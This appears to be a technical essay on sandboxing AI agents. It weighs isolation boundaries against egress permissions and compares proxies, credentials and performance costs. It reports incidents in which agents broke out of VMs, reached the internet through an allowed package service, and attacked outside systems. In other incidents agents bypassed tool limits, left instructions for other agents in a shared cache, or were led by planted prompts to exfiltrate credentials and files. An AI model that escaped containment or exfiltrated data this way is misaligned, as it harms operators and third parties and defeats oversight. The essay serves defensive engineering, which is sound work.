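The filter can limit `read` and `write` to the channel because a program identifies an open file by a plain number, which seccomp can check. When the hostile program escapes the language's rules and calls `openat` or tries to create a network socket, the kernel returns an error.

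| What the hostile code tries | Ordinary process | Filtered process |
|---|---|---|
| Open the key through the language | Fails | Fails |
| Escape the runtime and open the key | Succeeds | Fails |
| Escape the runtime and connect to the attacker | Succeeds | Fails |
| Read secrets already in the runtime's memory | Possible after an escape | Possible after an escape |
| Attack a flaw in the host's kernel | Many system calls available | Only a few available |
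| Read the key through a supplied function that accepts any path | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The last row assumes the developer made `read_project_file` too broad. The harness then opens the key in its own process, where the runtime's filter doesn't apply. The script can't connect to the attacker, but it can still leak the key to the model's provider by including it in its result.

After an escape, the program can also send the harness any message over the channel, so the harness has to treat those messages as hostile and check every function name and argument. The harness should keep access keys out of the runtime's process, since a filter can't protect what is already in memory.

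mistral.rs offers a comparable choice for ordinary Python, which has no language-level restrictions. With its sandbox off, the Python process has the same access to files, the network and system calls as any other program the user runs. With the sandbox on, Linux applies seccomp, Landlock and namespaces. The command-line version uses the available protections by default, but mistralrs notes that a developer who builds the software into her own application gets no sandbox unless she configures one. Anyone who embeds a language runtime should check for a similar difference.

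### When the objection holds

The objection holds when hostile code can bypass the language's rules and the runtime's process has rights that the task doesn't need. The operator should assume that code can bypass a sandbox that hides parts of standard Python or JavaScript inside the application's own process. WebAssembly and separate isolates make a bypass much harder to find, but the flaws in Wasmtime and V8 show that the operator can't rule one out.

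The process's rights are easier for a developer to control. If the sandbox runs under an ordinary developer account, an escape exposes everything the developer can read. If it runs in a process with a strict system-call filter, no secrets and no open files except the communication channel, an escape gives much less access to files and network connections. Escaped code could still exploit kernel flaws through the permitted system calls, so code from strangers also needs a separate kernel.

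## Whether isolation fails at the boundary or through what it permits

A separate kernel protects the host from code that tries to break out, but an attacker often doesn't need to break out. In the virtual machine example, the planted command could read the private key if the developer had mounted the folder that contained it. Some engineers think the strength of the kernel or hypervisor boundary decides whether an agent is safe to run, while others think most harm passes through the network routes, credentials and shared folders that the boundary allows.

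### What the disagreement is about

People who consider the boundary most important point out that every other rule depends on it. Code that takes over the host can ignore the network rules, change any file and read secrets that the harness kept out of the sandbox. They also expect more escapes as models get better at finding flaws. After Trail of Bits tested a conventional virtual machine against an OpenAI model, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* that this kind of containment "won't work".

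The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is closer to the view that isolation fails through what it permits. It distinguishes sandboxing, which controls whether an agent can reach a resource, from what it calls bounded authority, which limits what the agent may do there. In its example, the operator of an agent that handled gym reservations had limited which part of the booking service the agent could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A stronger kernel boundary would have made no difference, because the agent was using access the operator had given it.

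A simple formula helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an agent is running hostile code. Let *p* be the probability that the code breaks through the boundary, *A* the damage it can do with the access the operator has granted, and *H* the damage it can do with control of the host. The expected damage is

(1 − p) · A + p · H.

A stronger boundary reduces *p*, and narrower permissions reduce *A*. The table uses invented numbers, with *A* = 20 and *H* = 100:

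| Expected damage | If p starts at 1% | If p starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 20.8 | 60 |
| Halve p with a stronger boundary | 20.4 | 40 |
| Halve A with narrower permissions | 10.9 | 55 |

The operator gains much more from narrower permissions if escapes are rare, and more from a better boundary if they are common. The disagreement is partly about how often hostile code escapes, and nobody has a good estimate of that for a carefully configured sandbox. Which improvement helps more also depends on the operator. A cloud company that runs strangers' code has a large *H*, because other customers' data is on the same machine, and it can often make *A* very small.

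Each service the sandbox can contact is also software that the agent can attack, so a new permission can increase *p* as well as *A*. The formula omits this effect because it treats the boundary and the permissions as separate.

### Two thefts that needed no escape

The most detailed evidence that permissions matter more comes from Anthropic's May 2026 account of what worked and failed in its own products.

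In one case, a phishing exercise in February 2026, an employee received an email that looked like a colleague's ordinary request, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt was routine setup steps, but among them was an instruction to send off the employee's cloud credentials, which Claude followed in 24 of 25 runs.

Anthropic's defences in the model didn't help, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic says a human contractor would have followed the same script, and concludes that only the environment could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials folder out of Claude's reach.

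The 24 runs all used one prompt, so they don't give a general rate for phishing. But they show that a model's resistance to text from strangers may not help when the text comes through its own user.

The other case involved Claude Cowork, which ran code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's API, which Cowork needs in order to work. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's workspace could make Claude upload other files from the workspace to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the approved list. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

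Anthropic now considers the allowlist a grant of capabilities, though it previously thought of it as a filter on destinations. An operator who approves an address also approves everything a program can do there, so when Anthropic approved its own API, it also approved uploads to any account on it. The same is true of code-hosting sites and many package registries, which are common allowlist entries and accept uploads from anyone with an account.

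The account also covers other failures, including the startup flaws in Claude Code and the companies' difficulty monitoring Cowork, but none of them involved a failure of the kernel or hypervisor. Anthropic found gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisor dependable throughout, and it advises others to be wary of custom components like its own proxy.

### How far Anthropic's experience generalises

This is one company's report on itself. Anthropic chose which failures to publish, and it could include only those its staff or outside researchers had noticed. An undetected escape from a virtual machine would not appear in the report.

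Attackers also tend to use the easiest route. If they can get an agent to upload files to an approved address, they have no reason to exploit a kernel flaw. The record may therefore show weaknesses in the permitted routes without showing whether the boundary was strong. Once operators close the easy routes, attackers may target the boundary more often.

The advice about custom components fits the upload through Anthropic's proxy less well than it fits some of the other evidence. The proxy enforced its rule of allowing traffic to approved addresses, and a widely used commercial proxy with the same rule would have let the same upload through. The mistake was in the policy, and a kernel or hypervisor can't correct it because it has no information about which Anthropic account belongs to the user.

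Anthropic is also confident in the standard components because they have withstood years of attacks by people. OpenAI's agents have since found hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel at modest cost, so that record is a less reliable guide to attacks by capable models. It is still a better guide to ordinary planted instructions, which usually involve no exploit.

### The incidents of 2026

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in the company's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026 reached the internet mainly through an internal package service that their sandboxes allowed them to contact, then compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

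This incident supports both views. OpenAI reports that two agents gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, so the boundary failed. But when one of them then tried to connect to the internet, OpenAI's network controls blocked it, and the agent still needed the package service to get out. The design also already included a strong boundary. The Stack reports that OpenAI's approach was to use microVMs, each with its own kernel. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, by a specialist in Linux containers, concludes both that containers fail because they share a kernel and that limited network access soon widens.

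The sandboxes were permitted to use the package service, but in practice the service was also part of the boundary, because it accepted their requests and had its own connection to the internet. The isolation held only as long as the service worked correctly. An operator should count any such service as part of the trusted computing base, whether or not she wrote it. OpenAI's package service was third-party software, so avoiding custom components would not have prevented the incident.

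Other evaluations accidentally left models connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to defeat a kernel to get online. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe. OpenAI reported a similar misconfiguration by Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for it.

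A test by the UK AI Security Institute deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had turned off its usual cyber safeguards for the test, so the rate doesn't apply to its released products.

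Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four less dramatic kinds of behaviour that followed the same pattern. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evaded the limits of its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. For an agent with web access, submitting a form is technically an ordinary request, and a rule about which sites it can reach can't determine whether it should have submitted the form.

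Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports that a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a commercial hosted service for running code, could let data leave over the network through an approved server, although the researchers who found it knew of no attacks. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, describes research by the company Pillar Security in which commercial coding agents stayed in their sandboxes but wrote shared files that a trusted program on the host later ran.

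Most of these cases come from tests that encouraged models to look for weaknesses, so they can't be used to estimate how often each kind of failure occurs. But an open or badly guarded route played a part in nearly all of them, and the boundary failed in only a few. For an operator who already uses an up-to-date virtual machine or gVisor, reviewing the permissions is the better next step.

### What the laboratories changed

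OpenAI's main change, described in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), was to train its most advanced models in an environment with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically. OpenAI can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The automatic stop matters more than the 35 seconds, because a fast halt is useful only once a person or program has noticed the problem. In July, agents reached the internet on the 8th, but OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led to its full investigation until the 19th.

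Some training tasks still need material from the web, so OpenAI gives its models a stored copy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that OpenAI then had its own agents test the new arrangement and that they found weaknesses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* groups the findings into escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. The first is a failure of the boundary, while the other two concern what the agents could reach.

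OpenAI also wants developers to document their safeguards before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as a long-term goal. Such a document could require the developer to list every service a sandbox can reach, which might have drawn attention to the package service earlier.

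Anthropic attributes its own incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes changes to containment and monitoring, and new practices for outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic reported its less severe cases as part of an effort to publish such accounts more often, and it notified each government agency involved. The UK AI Security Institute no longer includes internet access by default in its cyber tests.

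A laboratory can cut off internet access because a training task or an evaluation can often run on stored material. Most people who use agents can't, because a coding agent has to fetch packages and deliver its work. They need to keep a network connection open while limiting what passes through it.

### Four remedies

Suppose the developer's agent runs in a virtual machine with only the project folder mounted. It needs access to a package registry to run the tests and to a code-hosting site to upload the finished fix. The agent can't reach the private key, so the planted instruction targets the project's confidential source code, which the agent can read.

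With **default-deny egress**, the operator blocks all data from leaving the sandbox, then allows what the task needs. As in Claude Code's sandbox, the only way out is a proxy with a list of approved destinations. Here the developer lists the registry and the code-hosting site. The block must also cover DNS lookups, because a lookup carries text out of the sandbox.

The planted command now can't send the source code to the attacker's server, but it can still upload the code to the attacker's account on the code-hosting site, because that site is on the list of allowed destinations.

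**A proxy that checks identity as well as destination.** This closes the gap that Anthropic found in Cowork. For each request to an approved site, the proxy does more than read the address:

1. It decrypts the request. The programs in the sandbox must accept the proxy's certificate for this to work.
2. It reads the credential in the request and compares it with the one issued for this session. A request with the attacker's credential fails here.
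3. It checks the operation, for example by allowing downloads from the registry but no uploads.
4. It removes or refuses options that would make the approved site contact another address on the agent's behalf.
5. It encrypts the request again and sends it on.

Anthropic checks the session's token in this way for its own interface, and blocks headers that would make its servers fetch something from elsewhere. Checking operations takes more work because each service needs its own rules. CoSAI's standard, which is stricter still, calls for a control that ties every action to the person it is for, the operation, the resource and the conditions. It also calls for an agent that delegates work to pass on less authority than it has.

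The proxy becomes part of the trusted computing base and reads all the agent's traffic unencrypted. This is an awkward consequence of Anthropic's advice, because a proxy with rules for one company's services will usually be at least partly custom-built. The operator can limit the risk by keeping the proxy small, running it outside the sandbox and having it handle as few services as possible.

**Secrets added outside the sandbox.** The developer's token for the code-hosting site stays in a keychain or vault on the host:

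1. The agent's code sends its upload without the token, or with a placeholder.
2. The proxy checks the request.
3. The proxy discards any credential that came with the request, adds the real token and forwards the result.

Hostile code never receives the token, so it can't steal it. The third step also prevents uploads to the attacker's account, because every upload now uses the developer's account. The code can still misuse the token during the session, for instance by deleting the developer's other projects, so the token should cover only one project and expire when the session ends. Cowork's session tokens are an example, since Anthropic can revoke one without signing the user out.

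Sharing a credential between agents removes much of this protection. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same credential for its package service. After an outage in early July, it removed the credential from new jobs and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make, but the agents found another way through the service within days.

The last route is the project folder, where the agent can change a script that the developer later runs. The remedy is again to give the agent a copy of the project and review its changes before merging them. The harness can list every difference between the copy and the original, and no program on the host should open a changed file until the developer or an automated check has approved it. Files that the host runs or reads automatically, such as build scripts and editor settings, need the most attention.

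The harness also has to handle symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Anthropic warns that a program must follow a link to its target before checking whether the path is inside the permitted folder. Otherwise, a link inside the folder could pass the check and lead to a file outside it.

Human review is the weakest step. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated. A developer who must review forty changed files after every session may well do the same. A more realistic approach is for the harness to block or highlight changes to the few files that run automatically, and for the developer to review the rest as she would a colleague's work. Anthropic similarly fixed the startup flaws in Claude Code by not reading a project's settings until the user agrees to trust the project.

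No hosting strategy supplies all four by default:

| Remedy | Restricted subprocess | Container | Virtual machine | Language-level sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-deny egress | Yes in Codex, and in Claude Code once the user turns on the sandbox | No, Docker normally connects containers to the internet | Depends on the product | Usually, because the code has no network functions unless the harness supplies them |
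| Check on identity | No | No | In Cowork, for Anthropic's interface only | No, but a supplied function can always use the right account |
| Secrets outside the sandbox | Optional in Claude Code | No | Yes in Cowork and Docker Sandboxes | Yes, if a supplied function holds the secret |
| Review of files | Partly, since Claude Code blocks changes to some risky files | No | No, for mounted folders | Only if the harness builds it into the function that writes files |

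A remote model API supplies none of these for code that runs on the developer's machine. Language-level sandboxes do best because the harness has to supply every outside action as a function, which gives the developer an obvious place for each check. Containers do worst by default, although an operator can add all four to a container about as easily as to a virtual machine. These differences come mainly from choices the products' designers made and have little to do with how strong each boundary is.

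### Agents that influence each other

All four remedies control what leaves a sandbox but do much less about what comes in. The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) considers this problem in a September post, *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, in which he says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. His review of the OpenAI incident finds fault on both sides of the dispute. The agents' only permitted way out was the package service, which failed. He also criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the service in July without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

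Green, quoted in Willison (2026), is also concerned that agents in separate sandboxes found they could leave instructions in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what other agents did. He compares this to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. Here the worm would consist of text that takes control of an agent and an agent that passes the text on. Green argues that personal agents connected to email, Slack and shared documents have all the same ingredients. OpenAI researchers have shown that self-replicating instructions of this kind can exist, but when Green wrote, he had not seen any outside a test.

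The comparison seriously challenges the idea that a strong boundary is enough. A hypervisor can keep one agent's code out of another's memory, but it doesn't check the text that both agents may read. According to OpenAI, the agents didn't need a software flaw to set up their first message board, because the shared credential let them write files to the package service.

Something similar almost happened by accident at Anthropic. After the phishing exercise, staff posted the successful prompt in an internal Slack channel to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic then added a distinctive string to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

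Anthropic expects two related problems to grow. Agents keep more notes and memory between sessions, so a hostile instruction saved there takes effect again each time the agent starts. Agents also delegate reading to other agents, which can help if the second agent returns only a few structured facts instead of the original text, but can do harm if the harness trusts the second agent's report more than it would have trusted the web page it summarizes.

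An operator can close some of these channels by discarding the agent's notes after each task and giving each sandbox its own read-only copy of the packages it needs. These measures work poorly for email and shared documents, which are useful only because other people and their agents can write to them.

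## Whether stronger isolation costs too much to be used

A sandbox only protects users who turn it on, and Claude Code's is off by default. Some engineers therefore prefer a light sandbox that users hardly notice, such as Wang and Zheng's Sandlock. Others think microVMs are now fast enough to be the default. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that runs every agent job in its own Firecracker virtual machine, and argues that no stronger boundary starts quickly enough to be used for every job.

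Both sides accept that a microVM isolates an agent more strongly than a filtered subprocess does, but they disagree about how much it slows agents down and whether users will put up with it.

### What each boundary costs

No single study here measures all five kinds of sandbox on one machine, so the table combines several sources:

- **Filtered subprocess and container.** In May 2026, Wang and Zheng timed a trivial command on a six-core computer with 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18, and reported the median of 20 runs. They also ran the database Redis. The container's memory figure comes from *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), which ran agents in Docker on a large server.
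- **gVisor.** The start-up time comes from a comparison in Wang and Zheng's paper, which gives no test conditions for it. The running costs come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes healthcare agents on Kubernetes.
- **MicroVM.** *WebAssembly and Unikernels* (2025) timed Firecracker with a unikernel, a guest that contains one application and only the operating-system parts it needs. Northflank's *Firecracker vs Cloud Hypervisor* gives a best case for starting an ordinary guest, and a memory figure. The network speeds date from 2020 and come from Lin's review of the original Firecracker paper.
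- **Language-level sandbox.** *WebAssembly and Unikernels* also timed the WebAssembly runtime Wasmtime. *Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) measured the memory and processor use of a small WebAssembly program that helps control a mobile-phone network.

| | Start-up | Extra memory | Cost while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered subprocess (Sandlock) | 5 ms | Not measured | No measurable slowdown of Redis |
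| Container (Docker) | About 260 ms | 50 MB when idle, including the programs inside | Redis handles 24% fewer requests |
| gVisor | About 200 ms | A fixed amount, plus more for open files and connections | 20–40% overhead on sequential file reads, and 2–5 ms per new connection |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | 94 ms with a unikernel, at least 125 ms with an ordinary guest | Under 5 MiB, plus the guest's own memory | Network speed of 15 Gbps, against 44 Gbps on the host |
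| Language-level sandbox (WebAssembly) | 17 ms | About 22 MB | 29% more processor use |

The start-up times measure different things. Docker's covers running a whole command, while Firecracker's and Wasmtime's end when the sandbox is ready to run a command. gVisor seems to start faster than Docker even though it has more to set up, probably because its time was measured without Docker. According to gVisor's *Performance Guide*, Docker itself accounts for most of the time it takes to start a container through Docker.

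Firecracker's memory figure covers only the monitor. The guest's kernel and programs need memory too, and AWS gives each microVM 128 MiB by default.

Runtime overhead depends heavily on the program. Docker slowed Redis, but in another of Wang and Zheng's tests, where two programs exchanged small messages, it was as fast as running without a sandbox. For the mobile-network program, a container increased processor use by 65%, more than twice as much as WebAssembly did. That program needed less than 10 MB of memory without a sandbox, so the result may not apply well to a large test suite.

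gVisor's cost varies just as much. Its *Performance Guide* reports a large slowdown for Redis, though that test used gVisor's slowest way of intercepting system calls and an old Linux kernel. At the Chinese company Ant, 70% of applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%, according to gVisor (2021). Ant's engineers had first spent time finding and removing bottlenecks.

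A microVM can even be an advantage on a busy server. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran a memory-intensive program for 80 minutes and started another beside it every ten minutes, up to seven. Ordinary containers slowed down as others started because they all competed for the same parts of the host's kernel. The program in a Firecracker microVM was slower at first but then ran steadily, since the guest had already obtained its memory from the host.

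### Two hundred short commands

Suppose an agent runs 200 short commands while it fixes a failing test. If every command gets a fresh microVM with an ordinary guest, which takes 0.125 seconds to start, the added time is 200 × 0.125 = 25 seconds.

| | Fresh sandbox for each command | One reused sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered subprocess | 1 s | 0.005 s |
| Language-level sandbox | 3.4 s | 0.02 s |
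| MicroVM | 25 s | 0.13 s |
| gVisor | 40 s | 0.2 s |
| Container | 52 s | 0.26 s |

The second column excludes the small overhead of sending each command to a sandbox that is already running. The language-level row has little practical relevance for coding agents, because WebAssembly can't run many of the programs they need.

The model usually takes much longer to respond than the sandbox takes to start. *Caging the Agents* puts the model's response time at 0.5 to 3 seconds, so 200 replies would take 100 to 600 seconds. Starting fresh microVMs would add 4–25% to that, and starting fresh Docker containers 9–52%. A developer would notice the delay at the high end of those ranges, but she wouldn't notice any delay with a reused sandbox.

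A fresh sandbox often takes longer to start because it also has to load files and packages. *SpecBox* (2026) reports a delay on the order of seconds for each tool call, and even one second per call would add more than three minutes over 200 calls. *Readie* (2026) also attributes long start-up times to loading packages and datasets. A faster hypervisor would do little to reduce this loading time.

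Both papers propose ways to reduce the wait. SpecBox predicts which sandbox the agent will need next and starts it while the model is still writing its reply. Readie restores a saved copy of memory with the packages already loaded. In tests with 15,000 scripts, this shortened both the start-up and the total time. But Readie provides only container-level isolation, without a separate kernel.

A sandbox reused for a whole session is still disposable if the harness deletes it at the end, but commands run in it can affect one another. A hostile program that arrives with the third command can keep running in the background or replace a tool that the agent uses later. If the developer allows network access for the 150th command, the program may be able to use it too. Reusing the sandbox for a second session gives up disposability, because the program can survive into unrelated work.

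If every command runs in a fresh sandbox, a package installed by one command is missing for the next unless something has saved the change, so a coding agent can hardly work this way. Checkpoints are a compromise. *DeltaBox* (2026) presents a sandbox that can save and restore its state within milliseconds, so a harness can keep the installed packages and discard the changes a suspicious command made afterwards.

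Saving state can also be expensive in the cloud. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) applied AWS's microVM prices to recorded agent sessions. Shutting the sandbox down after each tool call cut the cost of running it by 65%, but the charges for saving and restoring its state raised the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on. At these prices, operators have a good reason to reuse sandboxes even if new ones start quickly.

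### How many users run a sandbox

Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel and published the results in October 2026. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38%) ran them in a sandbox, seven had stopped doing so and 35 had never done so.

Prasakis recruited respondents through his professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich, and Georgia Tech's online forums and chat channels. A third of the agent users worked in security. He therefore expects the real share of sandbox users to be considerably lower, and he treats the survey as an informal signal.

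Seven of the 35 people who had "never" used a sandbox said that the one built into their coding agent was sufficient. If all seven were using it, the share of respondents with some isolation rises to 49%. But most respondents used Claude Code, whose sandbox has to be turned on, and some of the seven may never have done so.

The 35 could choose several reasons for never having used a sandbox:

| Reason | People |
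|---|---|
| Had never considered it | 21 |
| Didn't know of any good options | 11 |
| Security benefit didn't seem worth the effort | 9 |
| Built-in sandbox was sufficient | 7 |
| Looked into it, but it seemed too difficult | 4 |

Only four of the 33 current and former users said their sandbox was slow or slowed down their machine, while eight complained about having to set everything up again, eight about networking and seven about sharing files. Six of the seven people who had given up on sandboxing said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

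These are small numbers, but both sides of the dispute seem to focus too much on milliseconds. Making microVMs start faster would help few of these people. Turning a sandbox on by default would probably help more, since the most common reason for not having one was never having thought about it.

### What agent software ships with

Two studies from April 2026 examined what agent developers provide. Wei (2026), in *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses*, classified 70 publicly available projects, nearly all of them open source:

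| Isolation | Share of projects |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Separate process | 45% |
| Container | 31% |
| WebAssembly | 7% |

In this classification, a separate process has only basic limits, so it can normally access the same files as the user. This suggests that about 62% of the projects would do little to protect the developer's private key. The classification has no separate category for virtual machines.

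AI agents helped read the code, and human researchers checked 15 of the projects, initially agreeing with 94% of the entries. The percentages still need some caution, because Wei also reports that 89% of projects combine stronger isolation with structured safety controls, which is impossible if 17% have no isolation.

For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Five run commands in Docker containers, and most of those were built mainly to solve benchmark tasks automatically. The agents that developers use interactively have much less isolation. Of Aider, Cline, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, Rombaut lists only Codex as having a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Prasakis lists a built-in sandbox for Gemini CLI too, so Rombaut's entry may describe Gemini CLI's default settings.

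Cline keeps a hidden Git history that can undo an agent's mistaken changes to files, but this doesn't stop a command from reading a private key and sending it off the machine.

Agents that manage email, browsers and other personal software can be even more exposed. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (June 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues examined OpenClaw and similar programs, which run with all the rights of the user who starts them. A flaw in any part of such a program can therefore expose everything the user can reach. The researchers collected 446 published security advisories for flaws in OpenClaw's code. That number partly reflects how closely people have examined a popular project, so it doesn't show that OpenClaw is less secure than its competitors.

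Scanning the code is a poor substitute for isolation. Zhang and colleagues set aside 217 of these flaws to test two code scanners. With their standard security rules, the scanners found 22% and 14% of the flaws. With the researchers' own rules, they found 67% and 75%, but also raised many false alarms on current code.

### Why isolation can replace some approvals

Many of these agents ask the user for permission instead. Claude Code originally read files freely but asked before it changed a file, ran a shell command or used the network. According to Anthropic, users developed approval fatigue within weeks.

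Most of what a coding agent does is harmless, so users' 93% approval rate doesn't prove that they were careless. But a user who approves 13 requests for every one she refuses will find it hard to keep reading them closely.

Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox, where Claude Code can mostly work without asking for permission, and prompts fell by 84%.

Isolation can replace an approval prompt when it already prevents the harm the prompt was meant to catch. If an agent wants to delete a folder on the developer's own disk, she has to work out whether the command is safe. If the agent is working in a disposable copy of the project, a wrong deletion loses only some of the agent's work, so it doesn't need to ask her. The kernel also applies its rules in the same way to every command, however many the agent runs.

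Checks in individual tools are less dependable than a sandbox around the whole agent. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and found that an agent could use the shell to write a file that the file-editing tool had refused to write. A sandbox would apply the same rule to both tools.

Anthropic also offers an automatic mode in which a model decides which actions to approve. It catches about 83% of the actions where Claude oversteps, so roughly one in six gets through. That may be acceptable inside a sandbox, where those actions can do only limited damage, but it is a weak defence for a laptop with no other boundary.

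A person still has to approve some actions. If the developer lets the agent publish code, the sandbox can't determine whether a change is ready. Fewer prompts might leave her more attention for such decisions, but Anthropic gives no evidence that users read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Where a strong boundary doesn't fit

Most agents don't need a graphics processor, because their model runs on a provider's servers, but an agent that trains models does. A container can share the host's graphics processor, but its code can then reach the host's graphics driver, which becomes part of the trusted computing base. A virtual machine usually needs the whole device to itself, which is impractical on a laptop with only one. Firecracker doesn't simulate a graphics processor.

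**Nested virtualization** is a problem in the cloud, where many servers are themselves virtual machines. Firecracker requires KVM, so it can run on such a server only if the provider exposes the processor's virtualization features. gVisor can use KVM too, though its *Performance Guide* warns that this works poorly under nested virtualization. But it also has modes that don't need virtualization hardware, so it is the easier choice on an ordinary cloud server.

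Firecracker doesn't run directly on macOS or Windows, so products for those systems use other virtual machine monitors. Cloud Hypervisor, unlike Firecracker, can use Microsoft's hypervisor and run Windows guests, according to Northflank. The guest operating system limits which programs an agent can test. SideKernel runs Linux, so Prasakis considers it unsuitable for testing native Mac applications, which a Seatbelt sandbox can run.

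Smaller incompatibilities can also be annoying. Prasakis tested five microVM sandboxes for Macs, including his own. In all five, programs in the guest got no notification when the developer edited a shared file on the host, so a tool that reruns tests after each edit might not run them. Only SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes could make a new network port available to the host without a restart.

Making a sandbox more convenient can weaken it. SideKernel automatically opens any port that a program in the guest starts using, and Prasakis accepts the risk that a hostile agent could offer a malicious service to the host this way. SideKernel also has a command that saves installed packages and settings so that the developer doesn't have to set up later sandboxes from scratch. But if she saves a sandbox that hostile code has altered, the new ones will contain the changes too.

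Stronger isolation is often more convenient for tools that need their own container daemon, such as tests that start a database in Docker, because a microVM can run its own copy of Docker.
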